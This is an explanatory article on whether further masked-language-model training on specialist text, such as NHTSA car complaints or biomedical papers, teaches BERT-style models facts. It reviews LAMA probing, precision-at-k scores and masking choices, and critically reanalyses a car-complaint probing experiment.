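# Does further training on a specialist text collection teach masked language models domain facts?

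## Masked language models, further training and fill-in-the-mask tests

A masked language model is a neural network trained to fill in hidden words in text. During training, a program hides some of the words in a passage and adjusts the network to give those words a higher probability. The network predicts each hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Chatbots use a different kind of model, which predicts the next word from the words before it. The best-known masked model is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018). RoBERTa, released a year later, has almost the same design but was trained on much more text.

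BERT's original training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. Someone with a large body of specialist text, such as hospital notes or car owners' complaints, can continue training BERT on it. Often the hope is that the model will learn facts the texts report, such as which drug treats which disease or which part of which car breaks. It is hard to tell whether this happens, because the model usually gets better at guessing words in the specialist text but could do so without storing any new facts.

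Masked models are still widely used in 2026, mainly because they can process large volumes of text with little compute. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists document retrieval, filtering training data for larger models and scoring answers in reinforcement learning among their current uses. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) recommends them for tasks where the output is a label, a span of text or a retrieval score.

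### How the training works

Before text reaches the model, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words are single tokens, but the program splits rarer ones into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less". It also splits many names of drugs and car parts, which complicates any test with a single gap.

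BERT's training program picks 15% of the tokens in each passage at random. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy", if the program picks "hairy", it replaces the word with a special mask token 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged 10% of the time. The program doesn't always use the mask token because that token never appears in the text that a finished model has to handle. Since any visible word could be a random substitute, the network also has to keep a usable representation of all of them.

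For each picked position, the network computes a vector that represents the position in its context. In the smaller version of BERT, this vector is a list of 768 numbers. An output layer turns the vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021) describes the task as classification in which every vocabulary entry is a class. The model therefore ranks every token in its vocabulary for any gap, and fill-in-the-mask tests measure where the right answer falls in that ranking.

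The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. Call the original passage x, the same passage with its gaps x̃, and the set of picked positions M. The loss on the passage is

L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over every i in M,

that is, minus the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens, given the text it can see. A correct token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The model scores each gap separately, so it gains nothing by making its answers to two neighbouring gaps fit together. Papers usually report the average loss per hidden token, or else the perplexity, which is the number e raised to that average. A perplexity of 18 means roughly that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

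Hiding 15% of the tokens is a convention. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, trained models of BERT's larger size with 15%, 40% and 80% of the tokens hidden. Perplexity was 17.7 at 15%, 69.4 at 40% and more than 1,100 at 80%. Yet on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the 40% model later scored 89.8, compared with 88.0 for the 15% model and 86.2 for the 80% model. The rise in perplexity is partly due to the harder task, since gaps are more difficult to fill when fewer words are visible. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the share at 30%. They trained on up to 8.8 trillion tokens and found that task scores stopped rising after one or two trillion while the loss kept falling. A lower loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more useful, and even weaker evidence about which facts it holds.

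### Further training, training from scratch and fine-tuning

Researchers call the first, general stage of training pre-training. Continual pre-training keeps the finished model's weights and objective and runs the same hide-and-predict procedure on new text, which needs no labels. The alternative is to start from random weights with only the specialist text and often a specialist vocabulary. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) recounts how two well-known biomedical models were trained, BioBERT by continuing from BERT and PubMedBERT from scratch. Continual pre-training has a practical advantage for testing whether specialist text teaches facts, because researchers can run the same probe on the model before and after the extra training. A comparison between BERT and PubMedBERT mixes the effect of the specialist text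 with the effects of a different vocabulary and of the general text PubMedBERT never read.

Unlike masked-word training, fine-tuning needs labelled examples, such as sentences marked with the relation they express. It also replaces the output layer over the vocabulary with a small layer that picks among the labels. A few thousand examples are typically enough, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Pre-training the smaller BERT took four days on 16 specialised chips, while fine-tuning took an hour at most. A fine-tuned model can no longer fill gaps directly, so Wallat and colleagues trained new vocabulary layers for such models to test which facts they retained. A model fine-tuned to answer questions had lost 53% of the facts, and one fine-tuned to rank search results had lost 35%. Masked-word training on new text was the best of the three at adding new facts, although BERT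 lost some old ones then too.

The common recipe for continual pre-training comes from *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020). The earlier BioBERT covered a single field and started from a model trained on less varied text. Gururangan and colleagues further trained four separate copies of RoBERTa, each for 12,500 steps, or about one pass through two to eight billion tokens from one field. They then fine-tuned each copy on two classification tasks from its field.

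| Field | Loss before | Loss after | Task scores without → with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 1.32 | 0.99 | ChemProt 81.9 → 84.2; RCT 87.2 → 87.6 |
| Computer science papers | 1.63 | 1.34 | ACL-ARC 63.0 → 75.4; SciERC 77.3 → 80.8 |
| News | 1.08 | 1.16 | HyperPartisan 86.6 → 88.2; AGNews 93.9 → 93.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.10 | 1.93 | Helpfulness 65.1 → 66.5; IMDB 95.0 → 95.4 |

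The biomedical drop in loss means that the typical probability of the correct hidden token (the geometric mean) rose from about 27% to 37%, which is a lot. But the two halves of the table do not move together. Computer science had a slightly smaller drop in loss than biomedicine and much the largest gain on a task. In news the model became slightly worse at predicting words, and its task scores held up anyway. (The apparent gain on HyperPartisan is small beside the variation between training runs.)

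To test whether the field of the text matters, Gururangan and colleagues also trained RoBERTa further on Amazon reviews and evaluated it on ChemProt, a task about chemicals and proteins. It scored 79.4, lower than RoBERTa with no further training. So the gains depend on using text from the task's own field. Classification scores cannot show whether the model learned vocabulary, style or facts from that text.

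Touchent and de la Clergerie note that continued masked-word training is still the standard way to adapt such a model, but they got somewhat better results by switching to next-word prediction for most of the run. The amount of training text has also grown. Lee, Wu and Chiang used 13 billion tokens of medical abstracts, hospital notes and descriptions of medical codes for *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025).

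### Fact triples and the LAMA test

Tests of factual knowledge usually start from a list of fact triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). A template such as "[subject] was born in [object]" turns every triple with the same relation into a sentence, and hiding the object turns the sentence into a probe, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model gets no training specific to the test. It fills in the blank, as it did in pre-training, and the tester checks how highly it ranks "Florence".

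Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built the first large test of this kind, LAMA, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. In their 2023 survey, *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues counted 44 datasets for probing facts, eight of them for particular domains, and LAMA was still the most prominent. LAMA draws on four sources. The largest, T-REx, has about 34,000 triples from the Wikidata database across 41 relations. Google-RE has about 5,500 facts about where and when people were born and where they died. The other two are ConceptNet, a database of common-sense statements, and 305 questions from SQuAD that Petroni and colleagues rewrote as sentences with a gap. They allowed only single-token objects and had every model rank the same list of about 21,000 candidates, so that no model gained from a smaller vocabulary. When a subject had several correct objects, they removed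 the others from the ranking before scoring the one being tested.

Two scores are in common use. Precision at k, or P@k, is the share of probes whose correct answer is among the model's k highest-ranked answers. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, takes one divided by the rank of the correct answer and averages this over all probes. Four of the answers that Petroni and colleagues printed for BERT-large, the 340-million-parameter version, make a small example:

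| Probe | Top answers, in order | Correct answer | Rank | 1 / rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolphe Adam died in ___ | Paris, London, Vienna, Berlin, Brussels | Paris | 1 | 1.00 |
| Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___ | Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan, Bologna | Florence | 2 | 0.50 |
| Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position | centre, center, midfielder, forward, midfield | midfielder | 3 | 0.33 |
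| Joe Cocker is represented by music label ___ | EMI, BMG, Universal, Capitol, Columbia | Capitol | 4 | 0.25 |

On these four probes, P@1 is 25%, P@3 is 75% and P@5 is 100%. MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.25) / 4, or 0.52. P@1 is the strictest of these measures and discards information. For Conti, the model gave Rome and Florence nearly the same probability, about one in six each, and P@1 counts that as a failure. In the third row, two spellings of one wrong answer push the right one down to third place. MRR gives partial credit in both cases but is harder to put into words.

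The main results are old, since BERT dates from 2018, but later work still refers to them. On T-REx, BERT-base (110 million parameters) had a P@1 of 31.1% and BERT-large 32.3%. On Google-RE they scored 9.8% and 10.5%. Accuracy varied widely between relations. BERT-large was right 74.5% of the time on one-to-one relations, such as that between capitals and their countries, but 1.4% of the time on dates of birth.

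A model that always gave each relation's most common answer could have reached 22.0% on T-REx, so a good part of the 32.3% need not reflect any knowledge of the individual subjects. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT may have learned which names tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts. They also tested models only without further training, and did not measure how much a model learns from a given body of text. LAMA measures what a model can recall at one moment, so detecting learning requires running the test both before and after further training.

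### Word prediction, recall and use

When people report that further training gave a model domain knowledge, they may mean any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Domain word prediction, the weakest of these, means correctly filling gaps in the field's text, for whatever reason. *Pre-trained language models as knowledge bases for Automotive Complaint Analysis* (Viellieber and Aßenmacher, 2020) gives the example "gear ___ cable failure in auto transmission", from a car owner's complaint, where the missing word is "shift".

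Fact recall means naming the object of a fact from its subject and relation when the other words of the probe do not reveal it. For example, a model recalls the triple (amantadine, treats, influenza) if it completes "Amantadine treats ___" with "influenza" because of the drug's name. If it also completes "Insulin treats ___" with "influenza", its answer does not depend on the drug's name and does not count as recall.

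Fact use means that a model does better on a separate task because it has stored the fact. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to sort notes by illness, and one note mentions amantadine but never names the flu. The model has used the fact if it sorts the note correctly because further training had stored the link between amantadine and the flu.

The first claim does not imply the second, although both tests use a sentence, a gap and a ranked list. In the gear example, the visible words nearly determine the answer. Anyone who has seen the phrase "gear shift cable" a few times can fill the gap without knowing what the cable does or which cars have trouble with it, and the sentence does not name a car. Wettig and colleagues repeat a standard illustration of the same problem, in which the gap comes just before "Kong" and the model needs no other word to answer "Hong".

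Averaging the loss over all hidden tokens can also hide how well the model predicts facts, because most hidden tokens are ordinary words and only a few complete a statement of fact. If one in fifty does, an average fall of 0.34 on the other forty-nine would account for the whole 0.33 drop in biomedical loss in the table above, with no improvement on the facts. The model could even have got slightly worse at them.

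There is also some direct evidence that real sentences help a model find the answer. Petroni and colleagues took up to 100 facts per relation, found ten Wikipedia sentences stating each fact, hid the object and recorded its rank. A version of ELMo, an older model, came close to BERT even though it had trained on news and never on Wikipedia. With T-REx's short templates, this version of ELMo had a P@1 of only 4.7%, against BERT-large's 32.3%. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the first is an average rank and the second a share of first places, and ELMo may have seen some of the facts in the news. Still, the most likely explanation is that a full sentence narrows down the answer a good deal, and a short template removes most of that help.

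Showing that a model uses the facts it recalls also requires separate evidence. RoBERTa scored 2.3 points higher on ChemProt after further training on 2.7 million biomedical papers. It may have learned that certain proteins interact with certain chemicals, or it may equally have learned how biochemists describe such interactions, which would help it just as much to label a sentence that already states the relation. To attribute the gain to learned facts, researchers would have to show that it occurs on the examples whose facts the model has newly learned to recall, and is smaller or absent on the rest.

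## What the car-complaint experiment measured

The sentence about the gear shift cable comes from an experiment in which Viellieber and Aßenmacher gave the same probes to five models before, during and after further training on car owners' complaints. They wanted to know whether a model could store what customers report, so that an engineer could query it by giving it a sentence with a gap to fill. Carmakers' existing ways of analysing complaints had drawbacks. Classifiers sort complaints only into predefined categories, so they miss new kinds of fault, and formal schemas of parts and problems take experts a long time to build.

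The experiment probed each model repeatedly, rather than once as LAMA did, which makes it better for studying what further training adds. The scores rose a great deal, but it is much less clear that the models learned facts about cars.

### The complaints and the probes

The complaints come from the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, which collects them to spot safety defects. Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues report in *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry* that by October 2025 its database held about 2.05 million complaints under 751 component labels. Viellieber and Aßenmacher kept only the 502,445 complaints that came directly from customers. They trained on 90% of these, about 452,000, and held out the other 50,000 or so for making probes. They converted the raw text from all capitals to lower case and made no other changes to it.

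An average complaint has 36 words, or 45 to 49 tokens depending on the model. The training portion therefore has roughly 20 million tokens, about a hundredth of the smallest corpus that Gururangan and colleagues used. The last measurement came after 400,000 complaints, less than one full pass. Unless the training program repeated some texts, no model had trained on any complaint more than once.

The texts were probably cut short. A quarter of them have between 41 and 43 words, and the longest has 71, although the complaint field can hold 2,048 characters, according to NHTSA's *Importing Complaints data into MS Access* (2015). NHTSA instructs users to switch this field to a type meant for long text, and skipping that step could truncate the texts. If the texts were cut, the models were given the openings of many complaints but not the endings, where an owner is more likely to report what the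 mechanic found.

Viellieber and Aßenmacher chose which words to hide by taking the label that names the affected component in each record and splitting it into single words, which gave them 364 terms. They split the labels because, like Petroni and colleagues, they wanted answers that fit in a single gap. They then hid these terms one at a time in the held-out complaints, so a sentence with two terms yielded two probes. The ten most frequent terms are engine, hydraulic, service, brakes, system, cooling, antilock, air, power and seat. Viellieber and Aßenmacher acknowledge that some of these, such as "service" and "system", don't name a part on their own.

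These are corpus-sentence probes. In LAMA, the hidden word is always the object of a fact triple, and the probe names the subject. Here, the hidden word can be any listed term, anywhere in the complaint, and the rest of the sentence need not name a subject that the term completes a fact about.

### Scores before and during training

Besides the two sizes of BERT, the experiment included RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT) and the largest version of ALBERT, which saves memory by using the same weights in every layer. The table shows each model's P@1, in percent, by the number of complaints it had trained on. The last two columns show P@5 and P@10 at the start and after 400,000 complaints.

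| Model | 0 | 100k | 200k | 300k | 400k | P@5 | P@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 12.5 | 44.5 | 49.5 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 25.8 → 81.6 | 30.2 → 86.4 |
| BERT large | 27.1 | 49.7 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 63.8 | 57.1 → 84.8 | 65.0 → 88.8 |
| RoBERTa base | 35.8 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 51.5 | 61.8 → 80.8 | 71.1 → 89.2 |
| DistilBERT base | 25.5 | 56.5 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 47.8 → 82.1 | 57.4 → 86.9 |
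| ALBERT xxlarge | 43.3 | 60.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 70.0 → 84.0 | 78.3 → 91.2 |

Every model's P@1 improved, by between 15.7 and 46.5 points. These gains are too large and consistent to be noise, even though Viellieber and Aßenmacher report only one run per model and don't give the number of probes. Smaller differences, such as RoBERTa's drop from 52.2 to 51.5, may be noise.

The abstract puts P@1 above 60% for most of the models. After 400,000 complaints, only two of the five, BERT large and DistilBERT, were above 60%. Counting each model's best checkpoint adds ALBERT, which reached 60.6% after 300,000, but choosing checkpoints by their scores on the test probes slightly inflates the result. BERT base never reached 60%. The abstract's figures for P@5 and P@10 fit the table better, although it describes P@5 as "well above" 80% and RoBERTa's final score was 80.8%.

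BERT base shows the largest gain, at 46.5 points, but its starting score needs some caution. DistilBERT was trained to copy BERT and has half as many layers, yet before any further training it scored 25.5 against BERT base's 12.5. The gap in P@10 was even wider, at 57.4 against 30.2. A compressed copy doing twice as well as the original is unusual. The token counts are a small hint that BERT base's run differed in some way from the others. BERT base, BERT large and DistilBERT use the same vocabulary, so the same text should give the same counts, but the longest complaint has 106 tokens for BERT large and DistilBERT and 91 for BERT base. Whatever the reason, BERT base's gain is a poor guide to what further training usually adds. DistilBERT's gain of 35.6 points and ALBERT's of 15.7 are probably safer to cite.

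### What the gear-shift sentence gives away

The one complaint that Viellieber and Aßenmacher print in full as an example is "gear shift cable failure in auto transmission". It yields two probes:

- "___ shift cable failure in auto transmission", where the answer is "gear"
- "gear ___ cable failure in auto transmission", where the answer is "shift"

In the first probe, the gap comes directly before "shift cable". Very few English words fit there, and "gear" is the obvious one. The end of the sentence confirms that the subject is a transmission, but a reader hardly needs it, since "___ shift cable failure" would be enough. The word "shift" is the main clue, because "___ cable failure" could be about a battery, brake, clutch or throttle cable.

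The complaint reports a fact, that a cable failed on somebody's car, but the probe leaves the failure and the cable visible and masks only half of the part's name. Since the sentence doesn't name the car, even a model that had learned exactly which cars have this problem would have no advantage.

For the second probe, ALBERT's five highest-ranked answers before any further training were "wrench", "axle", "shifter", "shift" and "switch". The correct answer, "shift", was fourth, so the probe counted as a failure on P@1 and a success on P@5. ALBERT could evidently already predict the kind of word that belongs in the gap, and "shifter" is close to a synonym of "shift" here. If further training moved "shift" to first place, the probe would go from 0 to 1 on P@1. The model would have learned that people who write complaints call the part a "gear shift cable" rather than a "gear shifter cable".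 That is useful for processing complaints, but it is a matter of wording. Viellieber and Aßenmacher remark that P@1 may be too harsh, because plausible alternatives sometimes rank above the original word.

Other complaints give more detail. The website RecallCheck reprints one from June 2026, which is too late for this experiment but typical. It begins "The contact owns a 2026 Ford Expedition MAX" and reports that the steering wheel shuddered at 70 miles per hour because of a front suspension issue. Anyone can complete "the ___ wheel shuddered", where "steering" is hidden, but several parts would fit "a front ___ issue", where "suspension" is hidden. A model that had learned from earlier complaints that this vehicle has suspension trouble would have an advantage on the second probe, although the shuddering wheel is a strong clue by itself. Viellieber and Aßenmacher's method would produce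 both kinds of probe, and P@1 would count them equally. They don't report how many of their probes name a vehicle or leave more than one part plausible, so the share that could reveal a learned fact is unknown.

### Why most of the gain came early

BERT base made 69% of its total gain in P@1 over the first 100,000 complaints (about 4.5 million tokens), BERT large made 62% and DistilBERT made 87%. RoBERTa and ALBERT made all of their lasting gains over the same complaints. A model can quickly learn several things from such text that would raise its score without learning any facts about particular cars.

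Further training can teach a model what kind of word to expect. Viellieber and Aßenmacher note that only ALBERT consistently offered technical terms before further training. The other models had learned mostly from edited prose, whereas a complaint like the gear-shift example has no verb, article or capital letters. Every correct answer in this test is one of 364 terms, nearly all of them related to cars, so simply shifting probability from general words towards "engine", "brakes" and "seat" helps on every probe. The test can't detect whether this shift makes a model worse at predicting ordinary words, because it never hides one.

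A model can also learn the field's set phrases. In complaints, "air" very often comes before "bag", "engine" between "check" and "light", and "power" before "steering" or "windows". Complaints to NHTSA are particularly repetitive because owners don't write all of them. NHTSA told callers in 2004 that a representative would record their complaint, which probably explains stock phrases like "the contact owns" and "the contact stated". A few thousand examples would be enough for a model to learn most of these phrases.

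The scores fit this explanation fairly well. Before further training on the complaints, ALBERT already had the right answer among its top ten on 78.3% of the probes, so the visible words and general knowledge of English had narrowed most of the gaps to a few candidates. The answer was in the top ten but not first on 35% of the probes, and moving some of those to first place would be enough to produce ALBERT's whole 15.7-point gain. The five models' P@1 scores also moved much closer together, from a range of 12.5 to 43.3 before further training to a range of 51.5 to 63.8 after it. DistilBERT, which has the fewest layers, finished ahead of three larger models. If the test depended on storing many separate facts, the larger models should have had an advantage. These results would also appear if all five models had learned the same common phrases and were approaching the highest score that the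 visible words allow.

The models may also have learned facts. Both sizes of BERT gained about 14 more points after the first 100,000 complaints, which could reflect learning rarer phrases, links between particular cars and particular faults, or both. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Missing comparisons

Viellieber and Aßenmacher don't report a majority guess, the score of a model that always gives the most common answer, but the frequencies they print for the ten most common terms might let us estimate it. "Engine" occurs 42,903 times, and the ten terms together occur 244,856 times. If these were counts of probes, always answering "engine" would be right at most 17.5% of the time, and less once the other 354 terms are included. BERT base's starting score is below 17.5%, and all the final scores are far above it.

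But the counts most likely come from NHTSA's standard labels, not from the probes. With only about 50,000 held-out complaints, 42,903 "engine" probes would be a lot. "Hydraulic" comes second, ahead of "seat" and "power", though car owners are unlikely to write it so often. It occurs in one of the labels, "Service Brakes, Hydraulic". "Service" and "brakes" also have almost identical counts, 30,058 and 30,044, as they would if both came mainly from that label. The share of probes with the answer "engine" could therefore be higher or lower than 17.5%.

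Even comparison with an exact majority guess would rule out only the simplest explanation. A tougher comparison would be a lookup table, built from the training complaints, that gives the listed term most often found between the two words next to the gap. The table would rely only on those neighbouring words, so if it scored close to 60%, there would be little left for knowledge of cars to explain.

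The held-out complaints may also overlap with the training text. According to NHTSA's field list, one reference number can recur when a complaint concerns several components, so the same account may appear in several records. Viellieber and Aßenmacher describe their 502,445 complaints as distinct but don't say whether the texts differ or only the record numbers. Even if no two texts are identical, owners with the same defect often describe it in similar terms, and agency staff add the same stock phrases. Viellieber and Aßenmacher don't mention checking for near-duplicates or say whether they split the data at random or by date. Jones and colleagues distrust studies that predict recalls from the same database after splitting it at random, because information from later complaints can then help to predict earlier events.

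Even after duplicates are removed, fact recall is hard to test because a model can only have learned a fact from the training text if the text contains it. A held-out complaint about a fault that no other owner reported can't show whether training taught that fault. A complaint that nearly copies one in the training text may test only memory for its wording. The useful test cases are complaints whose facts appear in the training text in different wording. Viellieber and Aßenmacher did not record which facts occur in the training complaints, so their results can't be separated into these cases. A stronger design would start from a list of those facts.

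Finally, the test leaves out much of what an engineer would want to ask about, because many parts and most descriptions of faults take more than one token. The paper calls this its most important limitation and gives "coolant system" and "not working properly" as examples. Splitting the labels into words makes them fit the test, but restoring "service" before "brakes" only requires the model to complete a part's name, not to identify which part failed.

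### What the authors claimed and what the scores support

Viellieber and Aßenmacher call their results promising, but they write that "severe limitations" stand in the way of replacing hand-built knowledge bases. They also want to find out whether a model can tell components apart when owners describe their faults in the same way, which comes close to asking whether the model has learned something beyond the wording. Aßenmacher reprinted the paper with the same scores in a doctoral thesis, *Comparability, Evaluation and Benchmarking of large pre-trained language models* (2021). The thesis describes the results as "partly promising" and presents the method as a possible future alternative to hand-built knowledge bases for some applications.

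In one place, the paper goes further and concludes from the scores that the models can represent the main points of customers' complaints and are "therefore able to represent domain-specific knowledge". That is right if knowledge is taken loosely to include the vocabulary and habits of a field. But the aim stated in the introduction was to test whether a model can store customers' opinions about products in its weights. A query about such an opinion would have to name the product, and the paper's example probes don't.

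The experiment is good evidence that further training improves domain word prediction. The same models took the same test before and after training, the test sentences came from complaints set aside for testing, and all five models improved substantially. Undetected duplicates might account for part of the gain, but probably not most of it, because much of the language in complaints is predictable anyway. The scores are close to uninformative about fact recall, since one would expect them whether the models had learned many facts about cars or none. The experiment did not measure fact use, because filling gaps was the only task.

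### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the missing comparisons. The nearest successor in the same field is *Made of Steel?* (2023), which further trained RoBERTa and a smaller related model on vehicle-repair text so that they would supply plausible materials for car components. This is closer to a test of facts, because a component and its material form a triple such as (brake disc, made-of, steel), and the right answer depends on the component. A model could still guess some answers, since steel is plausible for many car parts. Three experts took part in the final evaluation, which helps when a question has several acceptable answers.

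The older kind of probe is still in use. *Domain-Adaptive Pretraining Enhances Water Treatment Semantic Representation for Large-Scale Structured Literature Mining* (2026) describes further training SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, on papers about water treatment. The researchers then took 200 articles that the journal *Water Research* published after February 2026 and hid words strongly relevant to the field. Using articles from after a fixed date improves on an unexplained split because the model is much less likely to have already read the test sentences. But the hidden words include "mechanism", "process" and "operation", which a model can often restore from the grammar and the neighbouring words, much as it can restore "gear" before "shift cable".

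## Choosing the corpus, vocabulary and masks for further training

Before training a model further to teach it facts, researchers have to choose which text to use, whether to keep the model's vocabulary, which tokens to mask and how many times to go through the text. They usually follow convention on all four, but the conventions were developed around word prediction, and some are poorly suited to learning facts.

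### Which facts the text states, and how often

It is worth checking which facts a text states before training on it. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat and colleagues estimated this for two collections they had used to further train BERT: the Wikipedia passages behind SQuAD, and MS MARCO, 8.8 million passages gathered for search engine research. They counted a LAMA fact as present if a single document contained both its subject and its object. By this measure, SQuAD's text covered 11.1% of the T-REx facts and 0.5% of the Google-RE facts. MS MARCO covered 38% and 1.9%, but much less densely, with one fact in about 700 passages compared with one in 30 for SQuAD.

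These counts cast doubt on some of the learning that Wallat and colleagues report. They treated a fact as learned if the further-trained model could answer its probe and the original BERT could not. The original BERT answered about 10% of the 5,528 Google-RE probes. After masked-word training on SQuAD's text, the number of newly answered probes was 27% of that original number, or roughly 150 facts. Yet the training text covered only about 28 Google-RE facts. The matching would miss a fact stated under a different form of a name, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. Most of the new correct answers were probably changed guesses that happened to be the right city or year.

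How often the text repeats a fact also matters. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained BERT from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what it had read. Each fact was a string of three made-up symbols for the subject, relation and object. They generated 800,000 random facts and put the first 8,000 into the training text once, the next 8,000 twice, and so on up to 100 times. They also shrank BERT to a single layer so that it couldn't hold everything. The model recalled about 80% of the facts that occurred 100 times, and almost none of those that occurred fewer than 15 times. (*BERTnesia* cites this as evidence that 15 exposures are enough for perfect recall, which is a misreading.)

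Fifteen is not a general threshold, though. In a second experiment, Kassner and colleagues included every fact just once, and the same small model did far better. It recalled all the facts that followed a pattern, such as "sparrows can fly", which resembles many other facts about birds, and about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, the model recalled all of them, but its score on the regular facts fell to about 90%. So whether a model stores a fact depends on how many other facts it has to store in the same weights and how often those occur.

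A specialist collection is likely to show the same bias. A model will learn more easily that antiviral drugs treat viral infections than that amantadine, an antiviral, also treats Parkinson's disease. This makes fact recall harder to test, because a model could also guess the regular facts from the type of drug.

Repeating a fact in the same words may not help much. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models, which predict the next word, on invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. With five biographies per person, each with different wording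 and sentence order, they answered 96.6%. With five different wordings but the same sentence order, they answered 41%.

To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a simple classifier to read a person's employer from the model's internal vectors at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it reached almost 100%. The model had stored something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta", so it could not recall the employer from the person's name alone. With varied biographies, the classifier could identify the employer as soon as the name had appeared. The percentages may not carry over to BERT, which sees the words on both sides of a gap, but ten owners' reports of a defect would probably still teach a model more than ten copies of one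 report.

If a field's facts are already in a database, researchers can write them into the training text. Lee and colleagues did this for Clinical ModernBERT, using a template to turn each medical code and its official description into a sentence. This guarantees that the text states the facts, but only in one wording. A probe that used the same template would test the model's memory of the sentence more than its knowledge of the code.

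### Keeping, extending or replacing the vocabulary

Continual pre-training normally keeps the original vocabulary, as BioBERT does, because a new one would discard the vector that earlier training learned for each token. SciBERT instead uses a vocabulary built from scientific text. A new vocabulary represents more of a field's terms as single tokens but, as with PubMedBERT, rules out a clean comparison with the original model.

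Keeping the old vocabulary makes training less effective for learning names. Suppose the tokenizer splits "amantadine" into three pieces. Random masking picks each piece separately, so when it hides one, the other two are both visible 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). The model then mostly learns to complete the name's spelling, which requires no information about the drug.

Whole-word masking avoids this by hiding all the pieces of a word together. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, hid the objects of known facts in Wikipedia sentences and asked several models to fill them in. Ordinary BERT-large restored 36.9% of them, and a version trained with whole-word masking restored 50.3%. But many of the objects were longer than one word, so part of the improvement may come from practice at filling several neighbouring gaps.

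Lee and colleagues kept ModernBERT's vocabulary and added clinical tokens to it. This gives common medical terms their own tokens and leaves the rest of the model intact. But it complicates before-and-after tests, because a new token starts with an untrained vector and the original model would almost never predict it. If the score on such a word rises from zero, much of the rise may come only from the model learning to use the new token. The safest probes for measuring what the model learned from further training are those whose answers were already single tokens in the original vocabulary.

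### Random masks and easy words

Random masking gives every token the same 15% chance of being hidden, whether it is a comma or the name of a disease. If the text states only once that amantadine treats influenza, a single pass will most likely leave "influenza" visible, so the model gets no practice predicting it. If the program draws new masks for each pass, the chance that it hides the word at least once in n passes is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 39% for three passes and 80% for ten. Even over ten passes, the model predicts the word only 1.5 times on average.

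Most of the remaining training effort goes into words the model can already predict. When the model gives the correct token a probability p, the training step raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. A drug name with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets about 20 times the increase of a comma with a probability of 0.95, although both predictions take the same amount of computation. *InforMask*, a 2022 paper on choosing better masks, likewise reports that words like "the" become too easy to be useful in the later stages of training.

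In *Knowledgeable Salient Span Mask for Enhancing Language Models as Knowledge Base*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022) measured how many tokens carry facts. Three doctoral students labelled every token in 100 sentences from LAMA's SQuAD set and 100 from Google-RE. They counted a token as fact-bearing if deleting it would make the fact in the sentence hard for a person to recover, and their labels agreed closely. About 42% of the tokens in the SQuAD sentences and 36% in the Google-RE sentences were not fact-bearing, and nearly two-thirds of those were prepositions, punctuation marks, or determiners such as "the". The share of tokens that are not fact-bearing is probably higher in ordinary text, because the LAMA sentences were chosen for stating facts.

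Wang and colleagues then hid each word in turn and asked RoBERTa to restore it, before and after further training with ordinary random masks.

| Sentences | Tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Fact-bearing | 14.9% | 39.2% | 29% |
| SQuAD | Other | 55.1% | 82.8% | 62% |
| Google-RE | Fact-bearing | 38.6% | 67.2% | 47% |
| Google-RE | Other | 83.4% | 93.5% | 61% |

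On the SQuAD sentences, further training improved accuracy by a similar number of points on ordinary and fact-bearing tokens, but the model had started with far more errors on the fact-bearing ones. Training removed well over half of the errors on ordinary tokens but less than a third of those on fact-bearing tokens. The model still got about six in ten fact-bearing tokens wrong, even though it had trained on the Wikipedia snippets that the test sentences came from.

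### Hiding the informative words instead

If random masking wastes effort, one remedy is to mask fact-carrying words more often, and researchers have tried several ways of finding them. Salient span masking uses a separate program to find names and dates, and masks those first. That program has to work on text from the specialist field, and one trained on news, like the one Wang and colleagues used, may well miss drug names and car parts.

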